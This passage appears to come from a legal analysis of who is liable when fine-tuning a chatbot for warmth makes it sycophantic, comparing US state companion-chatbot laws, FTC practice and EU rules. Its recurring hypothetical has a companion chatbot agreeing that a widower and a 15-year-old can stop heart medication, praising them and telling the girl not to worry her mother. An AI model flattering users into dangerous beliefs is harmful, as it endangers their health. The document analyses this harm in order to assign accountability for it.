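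Insurance is a more serious problem. A general model has so many uses that its provider can't foresee all the ways a customer might make it dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares this to *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), in which the California Supreme Court ruled for companies that had made valves and pumps for warships. The asbestos that harmed the claimant's relative came from other companies' products. The court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against unknown hazards in everything people might use with its product. This is a good argument against making providers pay for every harmful modification, but it is much weaker for the side effects of warmth tuning, which researchers have measured and providers can test for.

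Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because developers bear the costs of harm but don't receive all the benefits of their models. A developer that must pay whenever someone misuses information about a safe dose will train its model to refuse such questions, even though most people ask for good reasons. A provider that had to pay for every injury involving a companion app might ban persona tuning. Lonely people would lose a product they value, and so would companies that want a cheerful character for a video game. Under negligence, the provider can avoid liability by taking reasonable care, so it has less reason to withdraw the service.

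Liability can also discourage a provider from looking for problems, because testing its customers' models could give it the actual knowledge that an aiding-and-abetting claim requires. Ramakrishnan expects this disincentive to persist under any system that relies only on lawsuits, and therefore wants regulators to oversee testing.

If providers are liable only when they can see what their customers are doing, some may prefer to publish a model's weights rather than host the tuning themselves. Ramakrishnan notes that open release can also make it harder to prove which model caused an injury, though a companion app's operator should have a record of the model it used. Negligence law partly offsets these incentives, because a court can ask whether releasing the weights was reasonable. But a claimant would find it hard to show that a provider should have withheld a useful general model because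 someone might make it too friendly.

The best rule for warmth tuning is therefore probably limited and based on fault. A hosted provider should have to disclose side effects it knows about and offer a standard test with each fine-tuning job, and a provider of open weights should have to put the same warning in its documentation. Under that rule, the widower would recover nothing from a careful provider, even if neither of the other companies could pay him. Requiring companion apps to carry insurance would address the risk of uncompensated harm more directly than making the provider liable for an app it didn't design.

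## Companion-chatbot statutes and consumer-protection law

Several American states have passed laws on companion chatbots since 2025, but these laws would barely help the widower in the heart tablets case. They mostly require operators to tell users that the chatbot isn't human, respond to talk of suicide and protect children. None of the five compared here requires a chatbot's advice to be true. General consumer-protection law also covers companies further up the supply chain, because it forbids misleading claims about a product by any company. However, it is mainly a tool for regulators, and an injured user may get little money from it.

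### Five state laws compared

A lawyer needs to know whom each law binds, whether it covers truthfulness and who may sue. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares the Oregon and Washington laws with California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025). New York's law begins at section 1700 of its General Business Law. Colorado's governor signed House Bill 26-1263 on 29 May 2026, and the official summary is *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). An earlier text, *House Bill 26-1263* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), gives the bill as amended by the House by 20 April.

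| Law | In force from | Whom it binds | What it requires about truthfulness | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state | A notice that the chatbot isn't human, if a reasonable person would be misled | Anyone injured by a violation, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
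| New York General Business Law § 1700 | 5 November 2025 | Whoever operates or provides an AI companion for a user | Regular notices that the companion isn't human | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Whoever controls an AI companion or its platform, or makes it available to users | The same notice as California; for minors, also no material misstatement about the companion's identity, capabilities or training data | Anyone who suffers a loss or other injury, for the same amounts as in California |
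| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Whoever makes a companion chatbot available or controls access to it | Regular notices, and measures to stop the chatbot claiming to be human | The attorney general and private claimants, under the state's Consumer Protection Act |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | 1 January 2027 | Whoever develops a conversational AI service and makes it public, or offers one to consumers | A notice, and no statement that the output comes from a licensed professional or is equivalent to one's services | The attorney general, in the April version |

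All five laws also require operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm, which normally includes referring them to a crisis line. Oregon's requirement is the most detailed. Operators there must use evidence-based methods to detect such messages and clinical best practices to decide what more to do for someone who keeps sending them. Washington also requires the procedure to cover eating disorders.

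The rules on truthfulness cover what a chatbot says about itself, and rarely the advice it gives. If an Oregon teenager asks a chatbot whether it understands medicines and it answers that it knows as much as her doctor, that could be a material misstatement about its capabilities. If it only tells her that she can stop taking her tablets, the clause doesn't apply, because the chatbot has said nothing about itself. Colorado's rule on licensed professionals protects adults as well, but the chatbot in the heart tablets case did not claim to be a cardiologist.

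A right to sue can also cover fewer harms than it seems to. Gluck counts Washington among the states that allow private suits, because a violation of HB 2225 also violates the Consumer Protection Act. But that act compensates people only for injury to their "business or property", and in *Ambach v. French* (2009) the state's supreme court held that a patient couldn't use it to recover money lost through a personal injury. A user whose health suffers might recover little more than a subscription fee.

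Colorado's penalties could be large. The official summary of the final act doesn't describe enforcement, but the April version set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each unlawful output separately. If an operator recklessly let its chatbot tell 200 users that its advice was as good as a doctor's, the penalty under that wording would be $1 million.

### Who counts as an operator

These laws are aimed at the company that deals with the user, which in the heart tablets case is the company running the app. The studio almost certainly falls outside California's definition, because it licensed its model to another business, and a business that builds an app isn't a "user" in the ordinary sense. For this app, the provider falls outside it too.

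A provider can be an operator of its own chatbot, though. California's definition covers any system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. Gluck notes that definitions like this may cover general-purpose assistants even if companionship isn't their main use. OpenAI may therefore be responsible under SB 243 for ChatGPT but not for an app that a customer builds on one of its models.

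Oregon's and Washington's laws give a claimant a slightly stronger argument against a provider that hosts the tuned model, because both refer to control. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* covers a person that "controls" a companion, and Washington's law covers anyone who controls access to one. A host can switch the model off, which is a kind of control.

A court probably wouldn't accept that argument, because the duties fit only a company that deals with users. An operator has to display notices, spot messages about self-harm and publish how often it referred people for help. Washington's definition of "user" also lists developers separately from operators, which suggests legislators saw them as different groups.

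Colorado's final definition covers a company that develops a service only if it also makes the service publicly available. A company that develops and releases open weights may still fall outside the definition, because the service must be open to the general public and mainly simulate human conversation, and a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it. The April version also excluded software designed and marketed mainly for developers or researchers. The definition would more easily cover a volunteer who fine-tunes a model for warmth and puts it on a public chat page.

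New York's definition also covers the affiliates and owners of a business that provides a companion, so it could include a studio in the same corporate group as the operator, but probably not an independent one. None of the five definitions mentions companies that modify a model, although AB 316, California's rule against blaming the AI, does.

### California's attempt to define sycophancy

In 2026 California came close to regulating sycophancy by name. Two bills on children's safety, SB 1119 and AB 2023, defined a sycophantic response as one that validates a user's "preferences or desires", where the main purpose or effect is to optimise engagement. The bills would have required operators to prevent excessively sycophantic responses to children, meaning those likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or decision-making. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection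 described this wording in its April analysis, *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), and its later analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), shows that the wording was still in that bill in late June.

Neither definition became law. AB 2023 went to the inactive file on 30 August, and its authors signed on to SB 1119 instead (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026). The Assembly amended SB 1119 on 17 and 28 August, and the final text omits the definitions (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). Successive drafts published by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators also dropped a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risks and a child's right to seek punitive damages.

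Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" with a child. A ban on toys containing companion chatbots, described in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), also became law on 10 September 2026 and lasts until 2031.

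The abandoned definition still matters because other states may copy it. Its first weakness is that it covers preferences and desires but not beliefs. A user who thinks London is the capital of France doesn't necessarily want it to be. The committee's explanation of sycophancy mentions reinforcing users' "beliefs and preferences", so a court could infer that leaving beliefs out of the definition was deliberate. In dangerous cases, though, belief and desire often go together. The widower believes that stopping his tablets is safe and also wants to stop, so agreeing with the belief validates the desire.

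The engagement requirement would be harder to meet. The studio wanted a kinder tone, and the chatbot's answer mainly affected the man's health, not how long he used the app. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more inclined to return to a sycophantic chatbot, but a claimant would still have to show that engagement was the main purpose or effect of validating this user. Many errors caused by warmth tuning would probably have fallen outside the definition.

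The final wording is easier to apply but misses more. California kept the clause about compliments, such as "You know your own body better than any doctor," and dropped the one that might have covered agreement, such as "Yes, you can stop taking them." Agreement is more likely than praise to make somebody stop taking a necessary medicine.

Washington's clause has the same gap. It requires operators to prevent "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" by minors, so a claimant must also show that the praise was designed for one of those purposes. Oregon bars systems that give minors variable rewards or affirmations to reinforce their behavior or maximize engagement. An agreeable model arguably gives affirmations, but the clause seems aimed more at slot-machine-style rewards than at a chatbot that gives in too easily.

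### New York's flattery bill

New York State Senate bill *S. 9051*, introduced on 27 January 2026, takes a better approach to sycophancy. Its list of unsafe features includes outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". The bill doesn't define sycophancy, but the ordinary meaning includes agreeing with somebody who is wrong. A claimant wouldn't need to prove anything about engagement. This clause also wouldn't cover harmless compliments, because it applies only to outputs that put flattery or sycophancy ahead of the user's safety.

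The bill would extend liability further up the supply chain than any of the five laws in the table. Only an operator could violate its main prohibition, but an injured person could sue any "responsible party", which includes anyone who directly or indirectly creates or develops the chatbot. That definition plainly covers the studio and arguably the provider. If a user harmed themselves after the chatbot encouraged it, the court would presume that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the defendants proved otherwise. This would help with the hardest part of the widower's case, showing that the answer made him stop.

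Although the bill's title refers to minors, an adult might be able to sue under it. An operator could offer the listed features only if it had checked the user's age by an approved method and didn't know the user to be a minor. An operator that offered them without checking would therefore break the rule even if the user was an adult. The widower would still have to show that his injury resulted from the violation, and the defendants would have a strong argument that an age check would have let him through to the same chatbot.

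The bill's main problem is its breadth. It would also forbid a chatbot from using "I", "my" or "me" to describe itself to a minor, or from offering anything framed as a personal opinion. Those limits would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment than a rule about flattery that endangers someone. Gluck raises similar free-speech concerns about Oregon's limits on simulated emotional dependence and romance. California's and Washington's laws each have a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part, but Oregon's has no such clause.

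### The widower and a 15-year-old

Suppose the widower lives in California and was harmed in late 2026. SB 243 required the operator to have a suicide-prevention procedure, but he never said he wanted to hurt himself. He knew he was talking to a chatbot, so the lack of a notice saying so wouldn't have changed anything. Even the $1,000 minimum in damages is available only to a person whose injury resulted from a violation. In New York, he couldn't sue under the companion law.

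Adam's Law probably wouldn't help him either. From 2027 an operator must either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. If this operator chose the second option, it would have to take the same measures against flattery for him as for a child. But only a child, or a parent acting for one, may sue for damages, and prosecutors collect penalties for each affected child.

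Now suppose the user is a 15-year-old girl with a heart condition. She tells the chatbot she is sure she can stop taking her tablets. It agrees, praises her for knowing her own body, and adds that there is no need to worry her mother. She stops taking the tablets and becomes seriously ill.

If this happened in December 2026, California's companion law would protect her no more than him, because SB 243's extra duties toward known minors cover only notices, break reminders and sexual content. Adam's Law deletes those duties, apparently from 1 January 2027, and most of its replacements don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California's companion law seems to protect children less than before.

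Her position would be much better after 1 July 2027, when operators that admit children must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from attempting to treat a child's physical health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. Approving the end of a prescribed treatment is a doctor's decision, so a court could fairly call it an attempt at treatment, though the operator might argue that its chatbot only agreed with her. A separate clause on discouraging a child from sharing health concerns with an appropriate adult fits the remark about her mother, and the flattery clause fits the praise. The medical clause is the strongest of the three, and the only one that would remain if the chatbot had written just "Yes, that should be fine".

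One bad answer doesn't prove a violation, because the law requires only reasonable measures. But if the chatbot agreed with such messages in 41 of 100 runs, as in the invented replay, and the operator had never tested for it, the measures were plainly poor. The girl could then recover her actual damages and legal fees from the operator. A prosecutor could separately seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one. For a negligent violation affecting 1,000 children, the maximum would be $5 million, and the prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the chatbot had made each child ill.

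Her claim would be harder to make if the app prohibited children and the approved age check had wrongly identified her as an adult. Most of the duties apply only to operators that admit children, so she might have to rely on ordinary negligence. The other states set different thresholds. Oregon's duties apply if the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor, and hints in the conversation could give it that reason. Washington's apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors.

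The duty to assess risks is the closest Adam's Law comes to a rule on accuracy. An operator that admits children must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. A modification is substantial if it "materially changes its functionality or performance", which should include warmth tuning that raises the error rate. The assessment must summarise any evaluation of specified harms, including foreseeable physical harm, and explain how the operator tested for them. If the operator relied only on public tests, it must justify not doing others. The operator must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

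A before-and-after test with the app's own prompt would help an operator meet this duty. The law requires independent audits from 2029, but it exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue until 2032, so few companion companies will face an outside check on this work before then.

### Breach of a statute as negligence

A defendant's breach of one of these laws can also support an ordinary negligence claim. In many states, a defendant who breaks a safety statute without a good excuse is automatically negligent ("negligence per se") if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. California presumes negligence from the breach, but a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. Washington generally treats a breach only as evidence of negligence.

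The English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874) shows how strict the test can be. An order under a statute on animal disease required ships to keep livestock in pens. A shipowner provided none, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. The claimant lost, even though pens would have saved the sheep, because the order was meant only to stop disease from spreading.

The widower would have the same trouble even if the operator had no suicide procedure, because legislators required one to protect people at risk of self-harm, and he was harmed by a false answer about medicine. The 15-year-old has a much better argument, because Adam's Law protects children and its list of harms includes foreseeable physical harm.

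The presumption helps a claimant less when the statute requires only "reasonable measures", because proving that the measures were unreasonable already proves most of a negligence claim. It helps more when the rule is specific. Adam's Law, for example, limits a child's continuous session to one hour by default. If the girl's app had no such limit and the chatbot gave in during the third hour, she could point to a clear breach and argue that long sessions are dangerous partly because models tend to give in when a user persists. The operator would reply that the limit was meant to prevent excessive use, and a court might agree.

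Both California laws state that their duties add to those under other laws, so an operator can't defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it complied. Adam's Law bars private plaintiffs from basing a claim under the state's unfair competition statute on a violation of Adam's Law, but it doesn't similarly bar negligence claims. The studio and the provider can't violate a duty that binds only operators, but a plaintiff could still use the statute that imposes it as evidence that a studio selling to children's apps should have known about the danger.

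### Misleading claims about a model

Consumer-protection law doesn't depend on the definition of an operator. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in business, and every state has a similar law. Under the usual test of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

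In the heart tablets case, a regulator would do better to start with the companies' advertising than with the chatbot's answer. If the operator promised "honest advice from someone who cares" but its own tests showed that the chatbot often agreed with dangerous medical beliefs, the word "honest" would be hard to defend. "Someone who cares" is vaguer, and a court might treat it as ordinary sales talk. A specific claim such as "checked for safety with vulnerable users" would be much riskier if nobody had done the checks.

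Companies also need a reasonable basis before making a factual claim. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text. A studio that advertises "the same accuracy with a warmer voice" would need test results to support that claim. General-ability tests wouldn't be enough if it sells the model for conversations with unhappy people.

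Texas has used this kind of law to protect business customers as well. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a system that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. In a settlement announced in September 2024, Pieces agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. It denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

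This is the most useful precedent for the studio and the provider, because Pieces sold software to other organisations, not to patients. A studio that misdescribes its model to an operator and a provider that tells studios its tuning service leaves accuracy unchanged are both in a similar position. But the case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the attorney general's theory.

A regulator could also argue that a sycophantic design is unfair even if nobody lied about it. The FTC would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that its benefits don't outweigh the harm. Users can hardly avoid a fault they don't know about. The argument over benefits would resemble the one in a design-defect case.

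In December 2025, 42 attorneys general set out a related theory in a letter to AI companies including OpenAI and Character Technologies. They wrote that "sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns", as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Dark patterns are designs that undermine people's ability to make their own choices. The term usually covers things like a hidden cancel button, so the attorneys general stretched its meaning. Adam's Law defines dark patterns broadly but forbids them only in the interface for its required safety features. The letter isn't law, but a company that received it would find it very hard to claim later that it hadn't known about the problem. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 have since made similar arguments in court.

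In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. That investigation covers safety incidents and privacy more generally, so it may never produce a ruling on sycophancy.

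None of this would do much to compensate the widower. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. Many state laws let consumers sue, but often limit recovery to money lost because of the misleading claim, such as the price of a subscription. A public investigation could still help him by uncovering test results and internal messages that support his negligence claim.

### Suppliers and the Rytr order

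The FTC has sometimes pursued suppliers for giving other businesses the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. The idea goes back at least to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order against a manufacturer that put misleading wool labels on underwear made largely of cotton. The shops knew what they were buying, but the manufacturer's labels misled their customers.

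The FTC applied this theory to generative AI in 2024, in a case against Rytr, which sold a writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews. The complaint alleged that the feature could turn a few words from a user into a detailed review full of invented facts, and that Rytr had thereby given its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers. The final order, issued that December, banned Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the following month. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint hadn't supported a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

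After that reversal, the FTC is unlikely to pursue a provider merely because a customer could use its tuning service to make a sycophantic chatbot. The service has many honest uses, and warmth tuning isn't an attempt to deceive anyone. Suppliers that write false claims themselves still face a risk under the older form of the theory. If a studio gave the operator a brochure describing the model as "clinically reliable", and the operator copied the phrase into its advertising, the studio's position would be close to Winsted's.

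### Federal bills and preemption

No federal statute yet deals specifically with companion chatbots. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three newer proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. President Trump has pushed for preemption, in which federal rules replace state ones. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and the FTC to explain when federal law overrides a state law that makes a model alter truthful outputs. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and this one exempted child-safety laws from the preemption Trump wanted Congress to enact. Most state provisions on flattery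 protect children, so the exemption would probably cover them. A rule against endorsing false medical beliefs wouldn't require a model to alter a truthful answer in any case.

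## European rules on modified models

Two European Union laws are relevant to modified models. The AI Act, which regulators enforce, sets duties for companies that put AI on the market. The revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. A studio that fine-tunes a chatbot for warmth has few duties under the AI Act, but it could well have to compensate a user under the Directive if its product reaches the market on or after 9 December 2026.

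### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act distinguishes a model from the systems, such as apps, that companies build on it. Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the company that puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must document how it trained and tested the model, explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

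The Act contains no rule on when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider, but the European Commission (2025) addressed this in guidelines published that July. Under the guidelines, the company becomes the provider only if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indication of such a change is that it used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider has to document only its own changes and data.

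Warmth tuning comes nowhere near that threshold. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. Tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so comparing tokens is enough. Suppose the studio tunes Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, with a file the size of the one in the *Nature* study, and no answer is longer than 1,024 tokens:

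tuning = 2 passes × 3,667 answers × 1,024 tokens ≈ 7.5 million tokens

threshold = 15 trillion ÷ 3 = 5 trillion tokens

The tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of more than 600,000. To reach it in two passes, the studio would need about 2.4 billion answers of that length.

A customer that tunes a closed model may not know how much computation went into training it. If the customer can't estimate the amount either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 7.5 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is about one ten-thousandth of the lower threshold.

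The European Commission accepts that few modifications meet its criterion today, but expects more to do so as companies spend more on tuning. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a studio can safely assume that the amount of training it does won't make it a provider.

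The studio might still become a provider because of the name it uses. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidelines don't settle who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. In the firm's reading, the original provider remains responsible unless the customer markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg also think that branding can make a company a provider, though they would let it avoid this by choosing a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT". Branding is a poor way to decide who should check the model, because a studio could escape the rule by renaming its product.

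When a company fine-tunes a model on a host's servers, it isn't obvious which of the two modified it. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would often mean that the host counts as the modifier. If the host is also the original provider, the tuning doesn't create a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the threshold applies only to downstream companies, and that the original provider's own fine-tuning is part of the same model's life cycle. The same would be true of a company that trained the model, tuned it and ran the app.

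The operator of a companion app is normally the provider of a system, not of a model. Hacker and Holweg note that system providers have only basic duties, such as transparency, outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, and they don't treat an ordinary chatbot as high-risk. The Act's accuracy requirement applies only to high-risk systems. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but a company that only wanted a kinder tone would have a good defence.

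### Adding a review of consequences

The compute test is weak because it measures how much training a company did rather than what the training changed. In the *Nature* study, a tiny amount of tuning raised the average error rate by about seven percentage points.

Hacker and Holweg consider a much stricter test that would treat every tuning job as substantial unless the customer proved through thorough testing that the model's risks hadn't materially changed. They reject it as too burdensome for small companies. Instead, they propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what the modification could make go wrong. They borrow it from a method engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. If the review found a major risk, the customer would become a provider no matter how little computation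 it used.

The studio in the heart tablets case would probably become a provider under this test. Hacker and Holweg list inaccurate and harmful output among the relevant risks. In the invented replay with a plain prompt, the original model agreed with the widower in 2 of 100 runs and the tuned model in 20. A studio that sells companions to lonely people would struggle to call that a minor change. Hacker and Holweg would also normally treat a company as a provider if its feedback training left out the warning signs of a mental health crisis, which is a similar fault.

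But a review of the training data alone would find nothing. Hacker and Holweg put a good deal of weight on whether that data is likely to cause harm, and the studio's file contained only kind and accurate answers. The studio would also have to test the model before and after fine-tuning, or at least take account of published research on warmth.

The proposal also doesn't clearly limit which changes make a company a provider. Hacker and Holweg usually regard a system prompt as an insubstantial change, but they make an exception for prompts that introduce or amplify a major risk. In the invented replay, the operator's gentle prompt doubled the rate of dangerous agreement. If "be gentle" can make an app company a model provider, thousands of companies would have to review every change of wording. The new provider would mostly have to document its modification, since the duties to evaluate a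 model and reduce its risks apply only where there is systemic risk. Their test identifies the right company in this case, but being a provider wouldn't by itself require the studio to test its model on grieving users.

### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the rules for those who modify models. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it changed only a paragraph on how the Commission assesses voluntary codes of practice.

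Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An operator that sold its companion chatbot as a medical device might therefore have longer to comply.

Under the second change, when a company takes over as provider of a high-risk system, for example by substantially modifying it, the initial provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes". A studio needs a very similar warning about warmth tuning, but this duty doesn't apply to ordinary companion chatbots. The studio's customer would have to rely on the older duty of model providers to explain a model's limitations, and it is unclear whether that covers the side effects of later tuning.

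The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive power to supervise most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. In the heart tablets case, national authorities would normally supervise the operator instead.

### When the new Directive applies

Lawyers argued for decades about whether the EU's 1985 directive on defective products covered software. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product (Article 4). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date in May from "after 9 December", which would have left products first sold on 9 December under neither directive.

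Because the rules depend on the date, a single claim could fall under both the old and the new ones. If an operator launches an app in 2027 on a base model from 2025, the new rules apply to the app, but the old ones probably still apply to the base model. A model that the studio tunes in 2027 is arguably a new product.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany seems to be ready. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a vote for 8 October in the Bundestag, the German parliament. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that week that the bill had passed. On 1 December, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirmed that the new law would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

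Austria is late in adopting the Directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November and that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A private person generally can't enforce a directive against a company until national law adopts it. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and a claimant who lost out because of the delay might be able to sue the state.

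### False advice as a defect

Classifying software as a product leaves some doubt about whether a chatbot's false advice can be a product defect. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice and not in the printed paper.

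DataGuidance's *EU* quotes Recital 13 of the new Directive's introductory notes, under which the developer of software, including an AI system, counts as a manufacturer. But the same recital excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, so an operator could make much the same argument as a publisher relying on *Winter*, the American mushroom case.

The widower has a better reply in Europe than in the United States. Legislators deliberately included AI systems, and a chatbot does nearly all its harm through text, so it could hardly ever be defective if every false sentence counted as mere information. He can also argue, as he would against *Winter*, that he is complaining about the model's tendency to agree, not about one sentence. No European court has yet ruled on this under the new rules.

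If the court accepts that argument, he has to show that the app lacked the safety a person is entitled to expect (Article 7). Courts must consider foreseeable use and the particular needs of the intended users, which helps someone who was recruited to a companion app because he was lonely. He doesn't have to prove that the company was careless or identify a safer design, though evidence of a safer design would still be persuasive.

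### Which harms count

Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to most private property, and the loss of data that the owner didn't use for work. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A user diagnosed with a depressive illness after months with a sycophantic companion chatbot could claim if they proved the rest of the case. Loneliness, embarrassment or a ruined friendship wouldn't be enough.

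A claimant with a qualifying injury can recover all resulting financial losses, so the widower could claim his medical bills and lost earnings. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. A user who only lost money on a chatbot's investment advice has no claim under the Directive. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the German draft also removed a cap of €85 million for personal injury and a €500 deductible for property damage.

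### Who is a manufacturer

Under Article 8, the maker of the finished product is liable for a defective component as well as for its own mistakes, so the operator can't avoid liability by blaming the studio's tuning. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. The studio developed the tuned model, which is a component of the app, so the studio appears to be liable on this basis alone.

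There is a second route for companies that modify finished products. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer. If no safety law sets a threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions (Article 4):

1. It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee.
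2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

Warmth tuning meets the second condition in the heart tablets case, but it is doubtful that it meets the first, which requires that the provider did not foresee the change. A provider that sells persona tuning should have foreseen a warmer tone, and by 2027 it should also have foreseen the errors. The studio's change therefore seems less likely to count as substantial as the danger becomes better known, a problem shared by some of the American bills.

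Hacker and Holweg would avoid this by using the AI Act's definition, so any company that becomes a new provider under the Act would also become a new manufacturer. This would make the two laws consistent, but the result depends on which AI Act test a court adopts. The studio would become a manufacturer this way under their combined test, but not under the Commission's threshold, which is based on computing power. Computing power has nothing to do with whether an injured person deserves compensation. The Commission also limits its guidelines to the AI Act, which is a good reason for courts not to use the threshold in liability cases.

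The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" matters most for hosted tuning. Under Article 4, a manufacturer has control if it carries out, authorises or consents to a modification. A provider that runs the tuning job does at least one of these, so the second route doesn't seem to fit a studio that uses the provider's own service. The studio would still be liable as the maker of a component, and the provider may remain responsible for the modified model.

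A provider that releases open weights takes no part in the tuning, but its licence permits modification, and a claimant could argue that this amounts to authorisation. A court would probably require more than a general permission, since otherwise the provider would be liable for changes it never saw. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects most volunteers. A company doesn't qualify for this exclusion merely because it charges nothing, since supply can be commercial without payment.

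If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and any authorised representative can also be liable under Article 8. A European operator that brings in an American studio's model could be liable as its importer even if someone else built the app.

### The defences in Article 11

Each company has to prove its own defence. Several of them could matter here:

- **The defect came later.** A company escapes if the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. This is the natural defence for a provider of open weights. It isn't available if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, so a hosted provider may lose it.
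- **Nobody could have discovered the defect.** The test is the objective state of scientific knowledge, not what a small studio happened to have read. After the April 2026 article in *Nature*, this defence is very weak for warmth tuning. Member states may also remove it in some circumstances (Article 18).
- **The fault lies in the finished product.** A component maker escapes if the defect is attributable to the finished product's design or to instructions from that product's maker. The studio could blame the operator's prompt, but its model often agreed with the widower even without it. A hosted provider could say that it followed the studio's instructions. The studio would answer that it asked for warmth and supplied accurate examples.
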